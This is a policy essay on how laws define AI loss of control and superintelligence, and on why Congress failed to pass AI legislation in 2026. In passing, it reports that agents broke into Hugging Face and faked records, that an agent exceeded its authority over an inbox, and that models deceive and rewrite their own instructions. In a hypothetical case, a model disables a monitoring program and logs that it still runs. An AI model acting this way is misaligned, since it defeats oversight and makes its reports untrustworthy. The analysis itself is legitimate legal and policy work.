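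A few words can decide whether a law covers a company, so lobbyists have good reason to try to influence the wording. In 2022, while the EU was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI told officials that its language model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, Time magazine later reported. OpenAI could make that argument without opposing the law. It may also have believed the argument, which shows why it is so hard to tell confusion from self-interest while a law is being drafted.

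Drafters often replace a vague term with something they can measure or observe. This works as long as the substitute corresponds to the danger the law is meant to address. Maas calls a mismatch between the two "governance misspecification". For example, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was meant to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, and it banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union developed a missile that carried its warhead through space but came down before completing an orbit, which the ban did not strictly cover.

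### Why a good research definition can be a bad legal one

Maas counted 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, and thinks it is a mistake to look for the best definition without asking what it is for. He distinguishes three purposes. Scientists define AI to build it, so their definitions set the field's scope and goals. Other researchers define it to study its effects on society, so they need terms that cover the people and institutions around AI systems. Regulators need terms that identify the systems, companies or acts to which a rule applies.

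Researchers define superintelligence as AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. A paper on how to control such a system is no worse if one reader takes "nearly every" to mean 90% of fields and another takes it to mean 99%, but a prosecutor enforcing a ban on building superintelligence would have to pick a number and defend it. A developer would be in a worse position, because it would have to know before training whether the finished model will qualify. If tests afterwards show that it does, the developer has already broken the law.

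The legal scholar Jonas Schuett, whose criteria Maas adopts, says a legal definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Others add that people should be able to apply it in advance. No definition does well on all of these criteria. A numerical threshold is precise but goes out of date, while a phrase such as "highly capable" stays current because its meaning changes over time. Legislators also have to choose a definition early, when they know least about the technology, and may be stuck with it once they know more.

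The choice of definition affects policy before anyone writes a statute. Maas cites work by Murdick and colleagues, who found that which country appears to lead in AI research depends on what counts as AI research. Krafft and colleagues found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often compare it with humans, which may draw their attention toward future threats. If so, a legislator and her technical adviser can have different dangers in mind even when they agree on the facts.

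### Three attempts to write control into law

California's SB 53, the frontier AI law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, treats loss of control over a model as a catastrophic risk only if it could cause severe damage in a single incident. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The definition therefore excludes an escape that causes no harm, as well as a slow loss of human influence, which never happens in a single incident.

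The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days. These include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, though the legislature did not define loss of control. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

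OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows how much room for argument that leaves. The agents faked some of their records, but OpenAI could point out that they did so during a test of hacking ability. A regulator would answer that OpenAI designed the test to elicit break-ins, not deception. The two sides would then have to argue about whether the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Cotra would presumably say it did, and Klonick might say it showed that someone had left a system unsecured. The court would therefore have to settle the dispute between experts that the definition was supposed to spare it, because the increased risk is an element of the offence.

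The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, describes loss of control more broadly, as the risk of humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible sources such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals, and sets no minimum number of victims. It is also unclear how often a model must obey before its operators can direct it "reliably". This ambiguity matters less than it would in California's reporting rule, because the main duty attached to "loss of control" is to assess the risk and keep it acceptable. A company that reads the phrase too broadly will mostly have done unnecessary risk assessment.

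US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed federal AI testing in 2025. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains that the bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up an evaluation programme for the most powerful systems, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that do not comply. The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is among the broadest. It includes a system that acts against its instructions or beyond the authority its operators intended, so the incident with Yue's inbox would easily qualify. The bill defines superintelligence more narrowly, requiring long autonomous operation, performance that at least matches humans in most domains, and a potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. Both terms can be somewhat vague because Hawley and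 Blumenthal use them to tell evaluators what to look for.

The bill's definition of "deploy" may matter more. The text reproduced on congress.wiki defines deploying a system as releasing it, selling it or otherwise providing access to it outside the developer's custody. The bill would forbid companies from deploying a system that does not comply with the programme. The models that attacked Hugging Face remained in OpenAI's custody throughout, so a ban on deployment would not have stopped the company from running them.

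### The text of the superintelligence ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to prohibit superintelligence altogether, which makes its definition far more important. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their early September 2026 summary of the bill, gives two alternative tests. An AI system is superintelligent if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It is also superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

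The first test is much easier to meet than the research definition. The research definition covers only a system that "far exceeds" the best humans in nearly every field, while the first test covers any system that can "match" humans in general across a broad range of fields. A typical adult can't translate Finnish, draft a contract or find a bug in a program, and AI models on sale in 2026 can do all three. A court could reasonably find that these models are already illegal under the first test. The second test would be hard to prove in court. Nobody can safely run an experiment to learn whether a system can disempower humanity, so a prosecutor would depend on expert opinion, and experts differ by a factor of a hundred or more on related questions.

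The wording may have changed before the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a ban on systems that exceed human cognitive ability and does not mention systems that match it. This could be the journalist's abbreviation. If the bill's text did change, dropping that one verb would take many of today's products out of the ban, or at least let their makers argue that they are exempt.

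They might still fall under another clause. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans, modify their own functions, or give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Chatbots have been able to deceive people for years, and an agent that rewrites its own instruction file has arguably modified its functions.

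Perhaps the sponsors want the bill to cover this much. Sanders wants to slow the whole industry down, and the bill would pause advanced development anyway until a new federal department has written safety rules. But Casar said that the pause would not apply to all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. A system able to make those breakthroughs would probably match humans in many domains. Someone has to decide whether the bill allows such a system or whether its developers could face up to 20 years in prison.

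### Compute thresholds and how they age

The usual way around words like "superintelligence" is to count. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. For a typical language model, it is roughly

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens needs about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations. California's law and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill both apply above 10²⁶, so this model falls just short, and 5% more text would bring it in. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, a tenth as much.

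Lawmakers have good reasons to use training compute as a proxy for a model's danger. A company can calculate it before training starts, and small firms and most universities can't afford enough of it to come near the legal threshold. It also lets people who disagree about whether machines can have goals vote for the same law. But the danger depends on what the trained model can do, which compute doesn't directly measure.

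If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 will need 5 × 10²⁵ in 2027 and 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2029. By then a company could build an equally dangerous model with an eighth of the compute set by a 10²⁶ threshold and have no obligations to the regulator. Chips also get cheaper, so many more companies will train models above 10²⁶ in 2029, and most of those models will be unremarkable by then. Lowering the threshold would cover the small dangerous models but also more harmless ones, while raising it would exempt harmless models but also more dangerous ones.

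Companies can also improve a model without much further training by letting it work longer on each question or giving it better tools. California counts the computation used in later fine-tuning toward a model's total, but not the computation the model uses while answering. The state also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing until it had built a superintelligence would escape those duties when they mattered most.

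Maas recounts a similar problem in the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of high-performance computers and set the limit at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon exceeded that limit, and officials had to update it six times within a decade. Adversaries still got the computing power they needed, while American manufacturers lost sales.

The newer laws have some protection against this. In the EU, a company above the threshold can try to show that its model does not pose systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold and amend the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them. The EU's method adapts faster but gives less certainty to a developer that plans to stay just under the threshold.

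### How "Super Intelligence" became a word for all AI

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake" (quoted in Roll Call). The next day, Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence.

A week later, on 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) groups the order with his renaming of a gulf and a lake. Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, wherever the law allows. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term.

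The order also keeps the old meaning, so "Super Intelligence" covers whatever a 2021 statute calls artificial intelligence, namely machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. That includes spam filters. Drafters sometimes write what lawyers call an extending definition, which stretches a word somewhat beyond its ordinary meaning. This one goes much further, because the term ordinarily refers to machines that surpass all human minds.

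*AI by any other name?*, by Dickey, says this gives companies two vocabularies, which may refer to the same systems in some settings and not in others. A supplier asked on a questionnaire whether it uses "super intelligence" (SI) might have to answer yes for a federal customer, but the same answer would alarm a customer who understands the term as Bostrom does, to mean a system far more capable than humans. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) warns that federal terms could drift away from international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. Governor Newsom ensured that California's terms would differ from federal ones when, on 30 September, he ordered the state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it.

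Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to submit legislative language for a new federal definition and possible changes to the existing definition of AI. There was no public sign of a proposal by 6 December, when *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still explained the term using the borrowed definition. Kratsios may have met the deadline anyway, because the order did not require him to publish the text.

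Officials have mostly complied, and most of the confusion Giella found seems harmless. For example, on its page about Pax Silica, a programme to secure AI supply chains, the State Department introduces a flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, and half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names.

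The disagreement among politicians could do more damage. Representative Ted Lieu promised that Congress would say "SI" only for a frontier model that has reached superintelligence or comes close to it. In the same week, Sanders again called on Congress to ban superintelligence, which in the president's vocabulary means banning AI. The courts would not be misled, since the bill carries its own definition, but a voter who hears both Sanders and the president might well be. The confusion could also spread abroad. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* describes a private member's bill in the UK that aims to prevent "artificial superintelligence systems", by which its drafters at the campaign group ControlAI mean machines that might drive humanity extinct.

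The confusion is real, but in this case it is a by-product of politics, and a clearer paper on terminology would not have prevented it. The research meaning was easy to look up, and Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, had compared it with the president's a week before the order. The White House chose "Super Intelligence" because it thought the term better captured the technology's promise. Kratsios, who has to write the definition, had just urged the UN Security Council to avoid new international bodies that might constrain innovation, and Wiley expects that speech to guide his draft.

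### One AI system under each text

In a hypothetical case, a large, profitable developer has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The model does most office work about as well as a good professional, and only the company's own staff use it. One night it disables a monitoring program that keeps interrupting its task and writes in the log that the program is still running. Staff notice in the morning and switch the model off without difficulty, and nobody is hurt. The conclusions below are interpretations of the texts, and no court has ruled on any of them.

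| Text | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, critical safety incident | Unclear | The model deceived its developer, but this may not show a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Unclear | The model is above the threshold, but the Act governs models on the EU market and this one has stayed in-house |
| Hawley-Blumenthal, loss-of-control scenario | Covered | It overstepped its authority, and the definition requires no harm |
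| Hawley-Blumenthal, deployment | Not covered | Nobody outside the company has access |
| Sanders-Casar, "match or exceed" | Covered | It matches humans across a broad range of tasks |
| Sanders-Casar, if the text only has "exceed" | Unclear | It is faster than a professional but no better |
| Sanders-Casar, precursor characteristics | Covered | It deceived humans |
| Executive Order 14434 | Covered | So is a spam filter |

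If the developer had stopped training at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, California's law and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not apply, even though the model might have behaved the same way. If the developer had given even one customer access, the Hawley-Blumenthal rule on deployment would apply. These two tests are the clearest in the table, but they have little to do with what the model did that night. People would dispute most of the provisions that address its conduct.

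### How courts live with "reasonable"

Lawyers may find this worry about definitions naive, because much of the law relies on words that nobody has defined precisely. Drivers and doctors must take reasonable care, and US companies must not compete unfairly. British employers must keep workers safe "so far as is reasonably practicable", which a court in 1949 took to mean that they must reduce a risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Decades of cases, guidance and inspections have since established what employers must do about scaffolding and asbestos. An open term is also harder to evade than a numerical threshold, which a company can stay just below. Maas makes the related point that people still dispute the boundaries of "the environment" but don't find environmental policy meaningless.

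This is a good reply to the claim that a law on AI must wait for a theory of control. It is weaker as a defence of the texts above, partly because an employer working out how careful "reasonable" requires her to be already knows that the safety law applies to her, while a developer has to work out what "superintelligence" means to know whether the Sanders-Casar ban applies at all.

Courts also tolerate less vagueness as penalties rise. In 1921 the US Supreme Court struck down as too vague a wartime law that made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities. Eight years earlier it had upheld criminal penalties in antitrust law, which also involves questions of degree, and Justice Holmes observed that people's fate often depends on judging such questions correctly. Merchants and judges had been arguing about restraint of trade for centuries by then, so defendants had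 some guidance. There is no such tradition for machines that match human cognition, and it is risky to start one with a law that carries a prison sentence of up to 20 years.

Drafters can combine the two approaches by using a number to decide which companies the law covers and an open standard to decide what those companies must do. California and the EU have more or less done this. Dangerous models can still fall outside the law if the number is obsolete, but the companies above it can't comply just by meeting a numerical target.

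Congress could also let an agency define terms that a law leaves open. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, but it accepted that Congress may openly give an agency discretion, including through words like "reasonable". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that takes this route. It would allow the Commerce Department's AI centre to require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to set those levels itself. The draft also provides for tests before a company uses a model internally, which closes the gap that the word "deploy" leaves in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

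The agency would need time to decide what "meaningful" means, and companies would lobby it over every level. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. British inspectors had far longer than that to work out what was reasonably practicable on a building site. AI may also become more capable while the agency is deciding, a problem the inspectors did not face with scaffolding.

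## How the dispute over control became political in the United States

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024 to cover AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. The legislature passed it by wide margins in August, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September.

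The dispute over the bill did not follow party lines. Scott Wiener and Newsom are both Democrats. Nancy Pelosi and eight other Democratic members of Congress from California opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who had just endorsed Donald Trump for president, supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected, but Anthropic decided after some amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Yoshua Bengio supported the bill and Yann LeCun opposed it.

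Besides asking for better evidence, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and would miss smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. By then the legislature had dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the duty of care, and mostly asked companies to publish their safety plans and report incidents. Newsom could defend signing it on the grounds that a crude threshold does less damage when the duties attached to it are light, and that an expert report he had commissioned came out between the two bills. Still, he accepted the same threshold once these duties were gone, which suggests that the burden on companies mattered more to the outcome than the definition of which models were covered.

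### Eight days in September

Congress faced the question in earnest in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk agreed within hours. When Congress returned the following Monday, the House had four working days left before members went home to campaign for the November midterms.

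On a visit to Ireland, President Trump blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day, he posted that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax. In the post, which *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) links to, he also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told NBC that he would recall the House and hold a vote "if we had the solution", but that Congress should not rush into rules it doesn't yet understand (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). Johnson decides what the House votes on, and his answer, taken at face value, is that confusion is the obstacle.

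Johnson's statement that "we have no solution" is hard to take entirely at face value, though, because members of both parties had already put several bills in front of him. He also gave other reasons for doing nothing that week. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. He also thought the fear of AI wiping out humanity was overstated. Even a perfect definition of loss of control would not address these reasons. He may well have been sincere, since a person who thinks a danger is small will reasonably reject any remedy with noticeable drawbacks. But in that case, his statement partly expresses a disagreement about how severe the danger is.

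### What the camps believe

Lawmakers were "all over the map" even within their own parties, according to *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026). Their positions fall roughly into four camps, and some politicians belong to more than one.

Trump, Johnson and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and now co-chair of his science and technology council, think the main danger is losing to China. Trump says "whoever wins AI wins". As evidence, he cites a statement by President Xi, which he describes as a promise to put nothing in AI's way, and a plant that Google wants to build in Finland because American permits take too long. This camp favours building fast, adding few new rules, and relying on the government's existing legal powers. A US statute can't bind a Chinese laboratory, and if the warnings are exaggerated, slowing down gives up a lead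 and a lot of economic growth without any benefit. But winning the race helps only if the winner can control what it has built, and whether it can is disputed.

Not every Republican accepts this. Senator Thom Tillis, who is retiring, rejected the word "hoax". He wanted the industry to organise something like a Manhattan Project to work out its own rules, some of which Congress could then write into law.

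A second group, with members in both parties, wants companies to test their most capable models and report what they find. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that recent break-ins by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents can do. Hawley noted that the administration was already testing models informally and said he wanted "to put a little more process around it". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, including whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Such duties are attractive because they would provide useful information if the danger is large and impose little burden if it is not. Critics usually object that they add paperwork without changing what companies do.

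Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development. They rely on the testimony of the people building the systems, and on the fact that nobody can show a superintelligent machine would stay under control. If those people are right, a duty to report is far from enough. In June 2026 Sanders proposed a public fund that would own half of each major AI firm, so that public representatives on the boards could block harmful decisions, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The fund could also pay dividends to citizens. This is in tension with his call for a pause, because a government that depended on those dividends would lose money whenever it paused the companies. Trump has also talked about giving the American public "pieces" of the firms.

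The remaining camp starts from harms that people can already see. A letter to the party's leaders from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) mentions young people who can't find a first job, families with rising energy bills, and farmers who fear that data centres will take their water, before it mentions catastrophe. These concerns are compatible with the others but compete with them for lawmakers' time. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled a session on AI legislation before the August recess because he wanted to focus on child safety.

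Some on the left think the debate about catastrophe is entirely a distraction. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), published in *The American Prospect*, argues that mass panic is the worst setting for making policy and that the government could use existing laws. Trump had made almost the same legal point a day earlier, posting that his government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the AI companies.

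### Where the bills got stuck

Much of the fighting in Congress was over pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Obernolte-Trahan bill would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years. When the draft came out in June, opponents of this provision included the AFL-CIO (the main federation of American trade unions), the American Civil Liberties Union, the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many of Trahan's own colleagues. A commission of House Democrats led by Ted Lieu and two others said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

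People who want AI regulation may oppose a federal bill that regulates AI if it also pre-empts stricter state laws. Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 10, California's rules score 4, Ohio has none, and a federal bill would set every state at 3. The bill would raise Ohio's score by three points and lower California's by one, so two legislators with identical views about AI could vote differently because they come from different states. The conflict is sharper in practice, because a company that changes how it trains models to satisfy California also changes the models used in Ohio. People who see it that way think the bill would lower protection everywhere. Industry has a reason to support the bill, since one federal rulebook is cheaper to follow than fifty state ones.

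These people can disagree without any of them being confused. Opposition to pre-emption was already strong in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans also disagree among themselves about the House bill. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supports pre-emption but wants AI legislation to come from the Energy and Commerce Committee and its chairman instead of from Obernolte.

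The most promising effort was in the Senate, where Cruz and the Republican leader, John Thune, negotiated with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to aides quoted by Reuters, whose account Stan relays, the draft would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models, though companies could challenge those decisions in court. It would also override state laws. On the same day, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself, while OpenAI was the most supportive.

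These descriptions sound like two different bills, but both could be accurate, because the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would hold. In this case people really were confused, because the negotiators had kept the draft secret.

*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) had already described a dispute over how far the law should go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was outside the negotiations. She wanted independent testing and strong federal standards, and opposed pre-emption if the standards were weak. Klobuchar insisted that government experts help verify and test models. By 29 September the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement", so any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

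The same day, the AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that there was still no new federal law by 2 December.

The last column of this table is an interpretation of the reports, and most of the measures had more than one obstacle.

| Measure | What stood in the way | Would clearer concepts have helped? |
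|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Newsom's doubts about the evidence and the size threshold; company opposition; his veto | A little. He later accepted the same threshold with lighter duties |
| Obernolte-Trahan | Pre-emption; Democrats who found it too weak; Republican leaders who preferred another author | Hardly |
| Cruz-Klobuchar talks | How strict to be, who runs the tests, pre-emption | Not much, though a published text might have |
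| Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill | Too little support for a floor vote; leaders who think the danger overstated | Only if they led to better evidence of severity |
| Lieu-Moran "kill switch" bill | Too little support; a short calendar | Perhaps, since critics disagree about which problem it solves |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Estimates of severity; China; divisions among Democrats | Partly, since its definition decides what it bans |
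| Any strong federal law | The threat of Trump's veto | No |

AI affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so responsibility for it is split among committees that, eNCA notes, rarely act together. This also causes delay, though the table leaves it out. Several senators have proposed a select committee to handle the work in one place. This might also reduce confusion, because the same members would hear all the experts, but it would take power from the existing committee chairs.

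### Why warnings from companies backfire

Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving its established firms. Sacks thinks Amodei's proposals are an obvious case, because they impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and small competitors cannot. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of its revenue, while a start-up with $20 million pays half. The large company might welcome the rule even if it did nothing for safety.

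An exemption for small firms, like the revenue threshold in California's law, removes most of this advantage. But Sacks has a narrower complaint about the many small custom models that businesses now use. Safety advocates also worry about those models, because people can download some of them and strip out the safeguards. Exempting small models would therefore leave a gap that safety advocates think is dangerous, while including them would strengthen Sacks's objection.

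On the left, Wimbish and Dayen suspect that the large AI companies want permission to coordinate, which would amount to a cartel. They also suspect that the companies' heavy investment spending may explain their wish for a slowdown better than safety concerns do, and they read Amodei's remark that the public needs "a stake" in AI as a request for taxpayers' money. Sacks fears instead that rules will crush start-ups, but he too concludes that the warnings serve the people who give them.

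Anthropic's warnings of catastrophe should carry a lot of weight with someone who thinks they threaten its business, but none with someone who thinks it would issue them whether or not the danger was real, to hurt its rivals. VandeHei and Allen take the first view, because most companies in history have fought limits on competition and the AI companies are begging for them. Trump's post started from the same oddity, an industry asking for rules that might ruin it, but he concluded that it was a hoax.

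Sacks argued, and Johnson repeated, that if the companies sincerely think the race is too fast, they can slow themselves down. Amodei replied in November that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single company that didn't restrain itself could endanger everyone even if the others were careful. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, also reports that Anthropic had put off training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. That is some evidence of sincerity, because delay costs money, but it also gives Sacks an example of a company slowing down without a law requiring it. A six-week delay shows little about whether a company could afford to wait long enough to solve the problem while its competitors carried on, and Anthropic told investors in its prospectus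 that it has to keep releasing models.

People can also reject a proposal because of who makes it, even if they would accept it from someone else. Anthropic drew a backlash when it drafted a safety bill in the autumn that defined a catastrophic incident as one causing 50 or more deaths, although California's law already used a similar threshold. The draft also included pre-emption, which Anthropic had broadly opposed, and one of its policy officials later backed away from parts of the bill. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that the episode added to distrust in Washington. Anthropic says it opposes pre-emption unless the federal rules are rigorous.

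Some of the distrust arose because Amodei attended the September gathering with Trump without mentioning that Anthropic's models had been involved in incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and the public on the evening of Friday, 9 October. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the agencies once it had finished its reviews. OpenAI faces similar distrust. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, says its policy proposals are vague and that it ultimately wants to stop states from regulating. The company says it talks to both parties and to statehouses across the country.

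Members of both parties distrust the AI companies. The Republican senator John Curtis told Curi he could hardly imagine a group more out of touch with ordinary Americans, and his fellow Republican Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei about "panic-inducing commentary". The Democrat Ro Khanna, who had signed a letter against SB 1047 in 2024, now says that people can't trust billionaires to keep them safe. A politician who distrusts the companies could reasonably either support stricter rules or ignore the companies' warnings.

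The companies' warnings haven't always failed. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's September essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development". One politician in a close race is weak evidence, but he did change his position after reading the essay, even though this put him at odds with Trump.

### Voters and campaign money

The public is much less divided than Congress. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, so at least 65% held both views. Amodei and most of his critics in Congress could both claim the support of this group.

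The 91% probably includes people who disagree a good deal, because "guardrails" can mean anything from a label to a ban. Trump used the word too, when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Polls on SB 1047 had shown how much results depend on the question asked. A national YouGov poll for the Economic Security Project, which supported the bill, found 78% in favour, while the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28% in favour among Californians.

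Republicans and Democrats worry about AI at similar rates but differ more in whether they trust the United States to regulate it. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but 54% of Republicans and only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate it effectively. Trump was president at the time, so the gap in trust may mostly reflect which party was in charge. If so, it could reverse under a Democratic president even if views about AI stayed the same.

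Both sides of the dispute have put money into election campaigns. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It first targeted Bores, who had sponsored New York's frontier AI law and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Senator Chris Murphy wants Democrats to make the industry's political spending itself a campaign issue.

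It isn't clear how much the dispute over AI control affected votes. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that AI was rarely the main issue of the 2026 campaign, although Sanders calls it a major issue all over the country. Democrats won both chambers, but both sides can interpret that result as they like.

### Testing confusion against interests

If confusion were the main obstacle, Congress should make faster progress on dangers it understands. The Senate talks are a fair test of this because Cruz described them as concerning catastrophic risks from biological and nuclear threats, which people can understand without a theory of machine goals. The negotiators had largely set aside the hardest concept in the field, but they still got stuck on who would run the tests and how much power the government would have. This is probably the best evidence in the episode that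 clearer ideas about control would not have produced a law in 2026.

Newsom's two decisions also suggest political disagreement more than confusion, since his objection to the size threshold no longer decided the matter by the second, though the threshold had not changed. The long fight over pre-emption suggests the same, because everyone understands what the clause does.

Interests don't explain everything. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to similar customers but took different sides on the Senate talks, and Amodei asks for a government power that could stop his own company's training runs. If the rival explanation counts this request as self-interest, and would count opposition to such a power as self-interest too, it fits every possible fact and predicts nothing. To make it useful, its proponents have to say in advance which rules a company will support. Sacks's version does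 better than most, because it predicts that large companies will favour rules with high fixed costs and resist those that exempt small firms while binding large ones. California's SB 53 is of the second kind, and Anthropic endorsed it before Newsom signed it, which is evidence somewhat against Sacks's version.

Confusion looks more important among Democrats. Basu finds them increasingly agreeing that the issue is urgent, but without a doctrine for what to do. Their proposals range from reporting duties to a ban, and no veto forced that division on them. Some of the disagreement is about values and severity, which definitions can't resolve, but a party whose members can't say which of several problems they are solving will find it hard to choose a remedy. Among Republicans, the president's position matters more. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, told Stanton that Trump's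 support for AI leaders had left Republicans no "room to maneuver".

The summer's accident, the Hugging Face break-in, also suggests that evidence alone may not settle the matter. Solender points out that Congress tends to cooperate after a crisis, as it did on infrastructure, semiconductors and gun safety after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. But the break-in had been public since July, and by his account the insiders' warnings in September, rather than the break-in, revived interest in existing bipartisan bills. None of those bills reached a vote before the recess.

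### After the midterms

Control of Congress will change in January 2027 while most of the intellectual confusion remains, which will roughly test which of the two was the bigger obstacle to legislation. If the new Democratic leaders quickly pass a bill, the previous leaders were the bigger obstacle. If they can't agree on a text, the confusion will look more serious than it did in 2026.

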